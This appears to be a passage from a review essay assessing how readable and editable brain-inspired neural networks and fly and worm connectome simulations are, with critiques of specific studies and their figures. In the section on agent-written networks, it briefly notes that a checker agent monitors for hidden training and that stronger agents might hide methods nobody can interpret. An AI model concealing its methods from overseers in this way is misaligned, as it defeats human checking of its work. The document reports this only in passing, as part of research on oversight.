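Suppose the planner is at (0, 0), the goal is at (3, 1), and the planner can go east, (1, 0), or north, (0, 1). East scores 3 and north scores 1, so it goes east. If a designer moves the goal to (1, 3), the scores switch and the planner goes north. The designer doesn't need to change any weights and can work out the new choice beforehand. To block a road, the designer just removes that action from the list.

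On abstract maps, the planner found routes nearly as short as those of a standard shortest-path algorithm. It is a good example of a network that designers can control because they know its algorithm. But that control depends on how accurate the planner's map is. If the planner has learned the wrong direction for some action, the mistake may not show until someone changes the goal.

### Synapses that follow a topic

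*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model developed at the company Pathway as a network of neurons that interact locally. Only a small share of the neurons are active at a time, and their activity is never negative. The trained weights stay fixed while the model reads, but a second set of connections changes according to a Hebbian rule and acts as its short-term memory. If one neuron fires with strength 0.5 and leads another to fire with strength 0.4, the connection between them grows by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The next time the first neuron fires at 0.5, this increase adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the second neuron's input.

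Kosowski and colleagues trained versions with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. On language and translation tasks, these did about as well as models of the same size that used the 2019 GPT-2 architecture. The comparison doesn't show how the brain-like design would perform at the scale of today's leading models.

The main evidence for readability is a "currency synapse" in a model trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. Its strength jumps after words for money, and it reacts to "livre sterling" as well as "British Pound". The researchers found it by searching for connections that separated sentences about currencies from other sentences. They then tested it on 50 new sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. When each currency sentence was paired with each politics sentence, the synapse had a higher value for the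 currency sentence in about 95 per cent of the pairs.

The new sentences make it unlikely that the match was a coincidence. Coincidence would otherwise be a serious worry, because a group of 8,192 neurons, the size in one of the researchers' models, has 67 million possible connections, and a search through that many is bound to turn up some that fit almost any topic. But the test does not show that the synapse affects the translation of currency names. A transistor's activity, for example, could follow the brightness of a pixel in Donkey Kong without controlling it. To find out, the researchers would have to silence the synapse and see which translations changed. That is a little awkward because the version of the model that runs on ordinary chips stores its memory in a compressed form, and they had to reconstruct the individual synapses from it.

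Activity in the model also falls when the text is predictable. When the model processed a random eight-letter word for the first time, between 4.0 and 7.5 per cent of the neurons in one layer were active. When the word repeated, the figure dropped to about 2.5 per cent. An engineer therefore has fewer neurons to examine at those moments, though not fewer overall.

Kosowski and colleagues made one deliberate change and checked it widely. They trained a model to translate between English and Spanish, copied it, and trained one copy on French and the other on Portuguese. They then put the neurons of the two copies side by side in a single model, averaged the remaining parameters, and tested the result without further training. The table gives the loss for each direction of translation, where lower is better.

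| Direction | Best separate model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| French to English | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese to English | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| English to Spanish | 0.35 | 1.45 |
| English to French | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| English to Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The merged model translated into English quite well, but it mixed up the other three languages, sometimes within a sentence. Some of the damage to Spanish happened before the merger. Training on French alone had already raised the English-to-Spanish loss to 2.57, and training on Portuguese had raised it to 1.79. The merger reversed part of that increase. A small amount of training on all the languages fixed the mixing.

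Kosowski and colleagues argue that testing two models separately does not validate a system built by combining them. Their own merger is a good example. They hope for a theory that would let engineers use small tests to predict how a very large network will behave over a long time, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. If it worked, the theory would help with inputs that nobody has tried, but it would probably be more useful for predicting the average behaviour of a family of networks than the effect of one particular edit.

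### From a fish's visual system to an image classifier

Li, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neuro-computing*, used lesions to find design principles. They built a spiking network from 52 categories of neuron in the zebrafish visual system, with 938 connections based on how likely each category is to connect to another. They trained it to predict the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. Then they removed groups of neurons without retraining the network and recorded how much the prediction error and the number of spikes changed.

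Removing ns_TIN, a group of two categories, reduced the number of spikes by only 5.8 per cent but raised the error by 11 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the group controls the flow of information using few spikes. Removing superficial_TIN, a group of 22 categories, raised the error by 87 per cent, and they concluded that this group keeps the network stable.

These conclusions rest on a network that could barely do its task. Its mean squared error was 0.932, compared with about 1.007 for always guessing the average, so it explained about 7.5 per cent of the variation in what it was predicting. Removing ns_TIN raised the error to 1.036, which is worse than guessing the average. The effect of removing superficial_TIN is also less surprising than it looks, because the group contains 22 of the 52 categories and its removal eliminated 64 per cent of the spikes. Removing random groups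 of the same size would show whether superficial_TIN is special.

Li and colleagues then applied the two ideas to ResNet-18, adding a small gate to one copy and a feedback module to another, and tested both on CIFAR-10. When the available computation was cut by a quarter, the copy with the gate classified 71.71 per cent of images correctly, and the original 65.91 per cent. When the images contained heavy noise, the copy with the feedback module scored 49.92 per cent, and the original 42.91 per cent.

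This is one of the few cases in which researchers used an interpretation of a brain-like network to choose a change and then tested the predicted benefit. But they trained each version only once and had no control with the same number of extra parameters. They also tested the gate only on reduced computing and the feedback module only on noise. The gate might have helped just as much with noise, in which case the two lesions would not have identified different functions. Engineers have used gates and feedback for decades, so it's hard to tell how much the fish contributed.

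### Sparse weights without the biology

The weight-sparse language models from Gao and colleagues are the best test of how much sparsity alone makes a network easier to understand, because they have little else in common with a brain. After each training step, all but the largest weights in each table of weights are set to zero. To find the circuit for a task, a program searches for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task when every other part is frozen at its average activity. Across 20 simple tasks in Python code, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same overall accuracy.

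A person needed about a day to understand one circuit. The circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark uses nine connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the network as a whole. The circuit that counts brackets is less self-contained. Six of its channels have 283 connections, and other components that help them have 1,217 more. An engineer who alters one of these channels to fix bracket counting therefore has to consider hundreds of other routes by which the change could spread.

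Gao and colleagues also used a sparse model to control a dense one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. They found a channel in the sparse model that encodes whether a quotation mark is single or double. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the channel to its value for a single one, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that predicts colons worked less well. Both changes moved the target behaviour in the predicted direction, but the experiments didn't measure whether they also changed the dense model's other behaviour.

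Small circuits can also be misleading, as Drori (2026) showed in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that does an absurd task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". So with enough parts to choose from, the search can put together a circuit for something the model never does.

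Another of Drori's tests, closer to an engineer's problem, used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her" because it refers to Rita. If the two people are always of opposite sexes, a model can take a shortcut by looking only at the second name and choosing the other pronoun. The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the sexes differed and 81 per cent when they were the same, so it wasn't using the shortcut. But when Drori searched for circuits using only mixed pairs as examples, many of the circuits used the shortcut and failed on almost every same-sex pair.

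An engineer who trusted such a circuit would expect failures that don't happen, and might try to repair a part of the model that already works. Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. Drori removed parts by setting their activity to zero. This gives smaller circuits than freezing the activity at its average, but may make them less faithful. One suggestion in the discussion of Drori's results is to switch off many different random subsets of the remaining parts, or the subsets most likely to break the circuit, which is similar to lesioning combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

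Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task beforehand. They remove a weight, find the places in a large text where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then only where it applies.

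Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test a rule for where a weight matters by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only in some places. Restoring it where the rule applies must recover at least 75 per cent of the effect on the loss, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25 per cent. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and the rule is "just after an opening quotation mark". If restoring the weight only in those places leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places leaves a rise of 0.009, they account for 10 per cent, and the rule passes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also reject any rule that applies to more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect.

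They counted a weight as explained only if its rule kept working on ten fresh pieces of text:

| Model | Share of nonzero weights explained |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models offer the most informative comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a simple explanation, but about nine in ten of the working weights in the sparse model still had no such explanation. The explanations are also limited because they are rules that describe when a weight matters rather than what it does.

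Sparsity doesn't always make a network easier to understand. In one comparison of vision models, the sparse models' circuits had about 2.5 times fewer connections than the dense models' circuits, but just as many active parts, and their neurons were no more selective. The training may have rearranged the computation without dividing it into simpler pieces.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect weight-sparse training to produce a leading model.

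### Networks that AI agents write by hand

In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts chose every connection in their networks themselves. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) returned to this approach in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, but had AI agents choose the weights. An agent writes the weights of a small network directly in code, without training. A fixed program scores the network, and the agent then revises the weights and explains the revision. This cycle usually repeats 30 to 50 times. A separate agent checks the saved versions for hidden training and for changes that people could not interpret.

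On 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as multiplication and sorting, every network that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote was correct on all 2,000 new examples. The agents usually reached perfect accuracy early and spent the remaining time making the network smaller. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters when Opus wrote them and 100,000 when Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, wrote them.

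One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by a method that goes back to Euclid. It repeatedly replaces the pair with their difference and the smaller number. For example, (12, 18) becomes (6, 12), then (6, 6), then (0, 6) and finally (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Three artificial neurons do one step, and the network repeats it 1,000 times.

Someone who knows this can predict where the network will fail. The slowest pair of numbers with up to three digits is (999, 1), which takes exactly 1,000 steps. The pair (5000, 1) would take 5,001, so the network would stop too soon. To extend the network to four-digit numbers, a designer needs to allow at least 10,000 repetitions, and can prove that 10,000 is enough. No other network in this section offers a clearer route to a verified modification, but this one is very simple and has an exact specification.

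Mehta and colleagues also devised a test of readability that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Opus describes a finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of Opus rebuilds it from the description alone. The rebuilt networks were also perfect on the 13 tasks, but this is weak evidence that the descriptions were informative, because Opus can write a perfect network for these tasks without a description. The networks' sizes are better evidence. Networks rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while those built without one had about 2,000 times as many. So the descriptions did convey how the networks work, at least to another session of Opus.

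The results on language were weaker. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive detects 1,515 hand-written patterns of words and counts praise as negative when it follows a word such as "not". Networks for two other language tasks also did fairly well, but on a fourth, recognising paraphrases, the agents did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The networks rebuilt from descriptions were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and their predictions correlated with the originals' at 0.74, compared with 0.51 without a description. A short description therefore leaves out much of what a language network does, even when the rebuilt network is nearly as accurate.

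Reading one of these models did lead to a correction, although the fault was in the data. The agents were building a model to predict brain activity in people listening to stories when its score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104. Mehta and colleagues looked at the new features and found that they encoded how far into the story each word came, not what it meant. These features raised the score by predicting an artefact at the beginning and end of each brain recording. After the researchers trimmed the recordings, the agents were able to build readable models based on meaning that did about as well as features from a version of GPT-2.

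The agents mostly combine textbook methods, and they have not managed to write deep networks in which each layer builds on the one before. That probably explains why they do worse on language. The method also depends on the agents' explanations matching what the weights do. Mehta and colleagues think stronger agents will need continued checking, in case they hide methods that nobody can interpret.

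### Biology, sparsity or small size

Most of these networks are both sparse and small, so it is hard to know how much the biology helps people understand them. Comparing Drori's two models shows that sparsity can help without any other resemblance to a brain, and the networks written by agents are readable without biological features.

Brain-like local wiring may make a sparse network easier to understand, as Seet and colleagues expect. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a penalty on large weights made a network sparse but left its two functions tangled together. Also penalizing long connections and swapping neurons separated the functions and gave a lower error than the weight penalty alone. The network was small, with four inputs and two outputs.

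It is less clear whether brain-like features made parts of the Dragon Hatchling readable. One of those features is sparse activity that can't go below zero, and theory gives some reason to think that this can favour separate codes under the right conditions. But Kosowski and colleagues did not look for currency detectors in an ordinary model of the same size. Without that comparison, the currency synapse shows only that a brain-like model can contain readable parts. There is even less evidence that spikes make a network readable, since Li and colleagues needed lesions to learn anything about their spiking network and still had to guess what the groups do.

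To compare brain-like and ordinary networks fairly, researchers would therefore have to match them for accuracy and number of nonzero weights. They could then add local wiring, spikes or Hebbian memory to some of the networks and see whether those networks became easier to explain.

Nobody has shown that a network as large as a leading AI system can be read this way. The largest network in these experiments is the billion-parameter version of the Dragon Hatchling, but the evidence for readable synapses comes from a handful of connections in smaller versions. Gao and colleagues found that widening a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think some complex abilities may have no simple description.

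They suggest the narrower goal of training a sparse model to match a large dense one only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception. AI systems could also do much of the work of reading circuits, but without a better test of whether a circuit is faithful, they would produce thousands of explanations like Drori's shortcut.

The last column of the table asks whether anyone used an explanation of the network to choose a change and then tested the result.

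| System | Borrowed principle | Task and size | Evidence of readability | Cost in performance | Change made and checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired modular training | Short wiring | Formulas, toy puzzles and digits; small networks | Visible modules; some networks written out as formulas | Small on digits, larger on some formulas | Single weights removed, but no repair |
| Neural circuit policies | Worm-like stages and neurons | Lane-keeping; 19 control neurons plus a larger vision network | Activity of each control neuron; maps of the camera image | None apparent on this task | No repair |
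| LuminaNet | Growth and pruning | Images and simple stories; up to 3.16 million parameters for images | Explicit connections | Well below the best image classifiers | Connections removed in bulk, but no repair |
| Planner from Maass's group (2024) | Cognitive maps and local learning | Finding routes on abstract maps | A scoring rule that people can follow by hand | Routes slightly longer than the shortest | Goals changed without retraining |
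| Dragon Hatchling | Hebbian memory and sparse activity | Language and translation; 10 million to 1 billion parameters | A few synapses that follow a topic | Little, compared with GPT-2's architecture | Two models merged; three languages became mixed up |
| Zebrafish network | Fish wiring and spikes | Predicting a chaotic system; 52 categories of neuron | Lesions of groups | Barely better than guessing the average | Ideas added to an image classifier, with weak controls |
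| Weight-sparse language models | Sparse wiring only | Python code; up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Small circuits and correct predictions of failures | 100 to 1,000 times the computing | Dense model steered; side effects not measured |
| Networks written by AI agents | Almost none | Algorithms, short texts and brain recordings; from under 200 parameters to about 190,000 on algorithms and text | Rebuilt from 200 words | None on algorithms, large on some language tasks | Yes, for a fault in brain-scan data |

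## Simulations built from a real brain's wiring diagram

A builder who copies a connectome knows every connection as accurately as microscopes and software can map it, despite not having chosen the wiring. In 2012 two neuroscientists, Sebastian Seung and Anthony Movshon, debated how useful that knowledge is. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Seung argued that a complete map could reveal how brains perceive and remember. Movshon replied that someone could know how all the neurons connect and still not understand how they produce behaviour. Even if Movshon is right, a designer can use the map as long as a model built from it correctly predicts what a change will do.

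### From a map to a running model

To make a connectome, researchers stain a dead animal's nervous system with heavy metals, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a table of how many synapses each neuron makes onto every other neuron.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the table for one female fruit fly's brain into a model of 127,400 neurons, in four steps:

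1. Count the synapses, n, that one neuron makes onto another.
2. Give the connection a sign, s. Software predicts from the images which chemical the sending neuron releases. If it is acetylcholine, the neuron excites others (s = 1). If it is GABA or glutamate, the neuron inhibits them (s = −1).
3. Give every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation.
4. Choose a single number, W, as the strength of every synapse in the brain.

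Each neuron then obeys

dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / τ

dg/dt = −g / τₛ

The first equation is the one given earlier for the leaky neuron, where v is the voltage, v₀ is its resting value, g is the input still acting on the neuron, and τ is again 20 milliseconds. In the second equation, the input fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes g by s × n × W in each neuron it connects to, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds.

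W is 0.275 millivolts. If one neuron makes 100 excitatory synapses onto another, a single spike raises the receiving neuron's g by 27.5 millivolts. But g fades before the voltage can rise that far, so the voltage peaks only 4.3 millivolts above rest, and the neuron needs to reach 7 millivolts above rest to fire. A second spike 5 milliseconds later raises the voltage past that threshold. A single spike would be enough only if there were at least about 162 synapses.

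Shiu and colleagues set W so that MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis during feeding, fired at roughly 80 per cent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. They took every other constant from earlier work on flies. Because they tuned W to produce this response, it is unsurprising that sugar activates MN9 in the model, but the wiring still matters. When they shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them before the shuffle.

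A connectome omits a good deal that affects how a brain behaves, so the model has to assume something in its place:

| What the map omits | What the model assumes |
|---|---|
| The strength of each synapse | All synapses are equally strong |
| How long signals take | The same delay everywhere |
| Each neuron's shape and electrical properties | All neurons are identical |
| Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells | There are none |
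| Chemical modulation, for example by hunger | There is none |
| Background activity | Every neuron is silent until something drives it |
| Plasticity | Connections never change |

### Predictions checked in live flies

Shiu and colleagues could switch any neuron in the model on or off and see what happened to MN9. To check the results, they bred flies in which light activates or silences a chosen type of neuron and watched whether the flies extended their proboscises.

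For the largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron from the feeding region, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 of them would activate MN9, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 92. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are much more impressive, because only 14 of the 106 types activated MN9.

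Of the 164 predictions that could be checked, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Without the large test, in which most of the neurons had no effect on MN9, the figure was 84 per cent. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the model would do on an interesting question.

Predictions about silencing neurons, which matter most to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour, were somewhat less reliable. The model predicted that silencing any of six types of neuron would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and it was right about five. It predicted that silencing any of five types would make no difference, and it was right about four. Earlier experiments had found five types that flies need to respond to sugar, and the model identified three of them. Overall, the model was right in 12 of 16 cases. Silencing one neuron also had less effect in the model when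 the taste of sugar was strong, presumably because other routes could then carry the signal.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted instead that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not completely suppress feeding on strong sugar, and live flies behaved that way.

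The second circuit Shiu and colleagues tested makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the first group activated the grooming neuron, and recordings from live flies confirmed this, though anyone reading the map would probably expect both groups to activate it. To find out why, they looked for other connections and found three inhibitory neurons that receive signals from the second group and connect to the grooming neuron. When they silenced those three in the model, the second group activated the grooming neuron as well. They had not yet tried this in a fly, but it shows how running a model can lead people to an explanation of one small circuit.

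Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that excites MN9. In a live fly, activating Phantom probably releases the third neuron from inhibition. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so there is no inhibition to release. The model also fails for another type, Usnea, which seems to work partly by releasing peptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

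Some predictions also depend on an assumption about chemistry. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but Shiu and colleagues treated it as always inhibitory. When they made it excitatory without changing the wiring, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the large test rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

### The same equations on another fly's map

Minnick and colleagues applied the same equations and constants to a map of a different female fly that includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. They set success criteria for 15 pathways with known functions, then activated each one in the simulation. Seven behaved as they do in the animal. As a rough rule, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the synapses onto its target.

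The sugar result only just passed the test. MN9 fired 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, but not at all when they fired 100 times a second, the rate Shiu and colleagues used to set W. Water, which activates MN9 in their model, did not activate it here. So a constant fitted to one map may not suit another, even one of the same species.

Part of the difference may come from how people made the maps. Minnick and colleagues point out that the software for their map found about 37 outgoing connections per Kenyon cell, a type of neuron involved in smell and memory, while an earlier map of another fly had about 200. Neuron counts differ even for the same fly. Minnick and colleagues simulated 172,433 cells, including 6,281 labelled as glia, which are support cells, not neurons. *The cyborg fly* (2026) counts 155,858 neurons in that fly.

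*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine versions of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing: one from each of four flies, and five more that changed one step of the map-making but not the fly. The number of connections ranged from 15,440 to 28,942. Differences between reconstructions were comparable to differences between flies and broke models that researchers had trained on the circuit. So even setting aside degeneracy between individuals, a designer who has worked out a delicate edit on one version of a map can't assume it will still work after the next round of proofreading.

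Researchers can estimate the missing constants by training the model. Srinivas Turaga's team at the Janelia Research Campus did this for the fly's visual system. They kept the wiring fixed in 50 models and adjusted the unknown constants until each model could detect motion. The models' activity largely matched recordings from 26 studies of living flies. Others doubt that such predictions hold for individual cells. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from many types of cell in the same system and found that cells with similar connections often responded differently. Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations may give a sketch of what an area does, but that researchers shouldn't trust every detail.

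### Simulated bodies and video games

Training also makes it harder to tell what the wiring contributes. People began arguing about this publicly in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu leads engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's video showed a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and then eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the engineers connected the 2024 brain model and a published model of the visual system to a published fly body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. A few neurons directed the body, with two types controlling turning, another controlling forward speed, and MN9 controlling feeding. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body, and the leg movements came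 from controllers that had learned to imitate real flies. The visual system was running, but the engineers describe it as somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

So we can learn little about the connectome from the simulated fly's walking itself. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger who tried to reproduce the fly found that the program seemed to be stimulating a walking neuron directly. The blogger had at first thought that the taste of sugar made the fly walk forward.

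Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and the combination walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Turaga as saying a random network might have done as well in Eon's fly. Shiu partly agreed, and called the fly "not a full blown copy". Reviewers of Brunton's preprint, *The digital sphinx*, welcomed it as an answer to the hype, but thought it overstated how complete connectomes are.

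*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections, and took 44 person-years of work. The nerve cord is useful to modellers because it carries the brain's commands to the legs and wings.

Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. Alex Wormuth's version of Doom converts each frame into signals for the fly's light-sensing neurons and uses the activity of other neurons to move, turn and shoot. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, the program is supposed to learn by stimulating two dopamine neurons when the player gets hurt, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. Wormuth warned that there was no evidence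 of learning, and that an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reported that the player still could not survive after thousands of rounds. In another demonstration, Mario repeatedly jumped into a wall.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not carry signals from the senses through the connectome to movement. The simulated fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been overtrained on one song, made little use of visual input and could not play other songs. Other programmers trained either a flexible program on top of the connectome or the connectome's own weights, and both kinds of training could produce the behaviour whatever the original wiring was. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, was therefore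 too generous in suggesting that such projects validate the map's practical usefulness.

A simple way to check whether the wiring matters is to scramble it and rerun the simulation. Minnick and colleagues did this with their simulated fly, which had no trained parts. They kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections but changed which neurons it connected to. The original fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources and the scrambled one reached 18 per cent, so the wiring clearly mattered in this case.

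The network mattered in a fairly narrow way, however. A rule that the researchers wrote by hand turned the fly towards or away from an odour, and the network supplied a value for how attractive the odour was. When they removed the mushroom body, a centre for smell and memory, the fly stopped approaching odours but kept walking. When they then fixed the attractiveness at 1.44, close to its usual 1.41, the fly again reached every source in a test arena, so a single number could replace that whole brain region for finding odours.

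*The cyborg fly* suggests that a fly's wiring can supply some parts of its control and engineers can add others. In its simulations, the wiring supplied reflexes, rhythms and commands, and these survived when the researchers replaced the fly's muscles with engineered actuators. Coordination did not emerge from the wiring, so engineers had to add it. This helps with modification in one respect, because engineers understand the parts they add.

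### The worm as a test of a complete map

The worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, is the best test of whether a complete wiring map is enough to simulate a brain. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its connections in 1986, but the magazine Asterisk still described simulating its brain as an open problem in 2025.

Researchers have been trying to simulate the worm since at least 1991, when Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös modelled how it moves. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University made a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The group didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that gave the right response. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, set out around 2011 to simulate the whole animal. David Dalrymple wrote that year that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, then abandoned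 his own attempt in 2012. The main obstacle was a lack of data on what each neuron and connection does in a living worm, rather than a lack of computing power.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) collected some of that data in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, held 113 of them still, and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the rest of the head. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, activating the first neuron reliably affected the second.

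They then compared these measurements with a simulation built from the wiring diagram. The two agreed in a general way, since directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost nothing. Randi and colleagues measured the overall agreement with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, and got a value below 0, meaning that the simulation did worse than predicting the average response every time.

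The connection strengths and signs might have been wrong, so the researchers adjusted both to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding connections that were not on the map. The agreement improved but was still poor. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a list of connections is enough, although the fit relied on simplifying assumptions about how neurons behave.

One reason is that worm neurons also signal by releasing peptides, which can drift to cells they aren't wired to. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, but activating it excited several neurons that it has no strong route to on the map. In mutant worms that can't release peptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared, and the rest of the network matched the map somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through peptides, sometimes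 in less than a second.

Recordings of how the worm's neurons responded when one was stimulated predicted its spontaneous activity better than its wiring map did. Someone who wants to know what happens when a neuron fires may therefore learn more by stimulating it and recording the result than by studying its wiring. The recordings are limited too, because the worms were immobile and sluggish even by the standards of laboratory strains. The experiments also activated only one neuron at a time, so they do not show what two changes would do together.

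Worm models have since improved by relying more on recordings. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. It stimulates them one at a time and compares the results with measurements by Randi and colleagues. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from its neural activity. To keep the problem manageable, it treats the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. That is reasonable for predicting movement, but it makes the model little use for working out what would happen if somebody cut a particular connection.

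Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. They compare a simulation to a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned. Editing a simulation is risky for a similar reason, since systems that behave alike can react differently to the same change.

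They also say that the field has no standard way to judge these models, and recommend testing both how well the models predict activity and how they respond to controlled disturbances. Recordings alone often can't determine a model's constants, and researchers very rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings from the same animal.

### Changing behaviour on purpose

Nobody seems to have designed a new behaviour for a fly or worm, produced it by rewiring a connectome model, and then checked what else changed. The Doom player was an attempt to teach such a model something new, but it has not worked so far.

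Minnick and colleagues came closest. Real flies learn to avoid an odour when dopamine weakens certain synapses from the Kenyon cells onto the mushroom body's output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. The researchers weakened these synapses in the simulated compartments that handle punishment, expecting avoidance to outweigh approach. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour before training, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it. The output of the avoidance neurons and of the approach neurons in other compartments barely changed.

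This was a deliberate change with a predicted effect, based on an understanding of how the circuit works. But biologists had already worked out that mechanism in real flies, which already behave this way. The result also depended on the rule that translated the network's output into movement. The table shows how many trained flies, out of 20, still reached the odour.

| How the rule read the output neurons | Only the punishment compartments weakened | All compartments weakened |
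|---|---|---|
| Approach minus avoidance | 0 (turned away) | 2 (mostly walked past) |
| Total activity | 20 | 19 |

A designer who knew every connection in the brain but not the rule could not have predicted which of these would happen.

Trying to change the simulated fly also exposed a fault that had gone unnoticed because the fly navigated well. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells. In the model it activated 68 per cent, and most of them kept firing after the odour had gone. The simulated fly avoided the odour almost as strongly after punishment alone as after punishment paired with the odour, so it had not learned to connect the two. The cause was a loop of neurons that kept exciting one another. After Minnick and colleagues cut one class of connection to 15 per cent of its original strength, the simulated flies learned to avoid the odour only if the punishment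 came with it.

The researchers also repaired a fault in the model. In real flies, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through electrical synapses onto a motor neuron. The map omits those synapses, and in the model the motor neuron did not respond. It did respond once the researchers added a connection by hand, equivalent to at least 104 ordinary synapses on each side. Again, they knew what to add because other people had studied the animal.

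These models therefore let a builder predict the effects of some interventions without a general explanation of the brain, mainly in short circuits that run from a known sense to a known movement. Their predictions are less reliable where the outcome depends on background activity, feedback loops or chemical signals. Outside the circuits that biologists have already studied, a builder has little information about which part to change.

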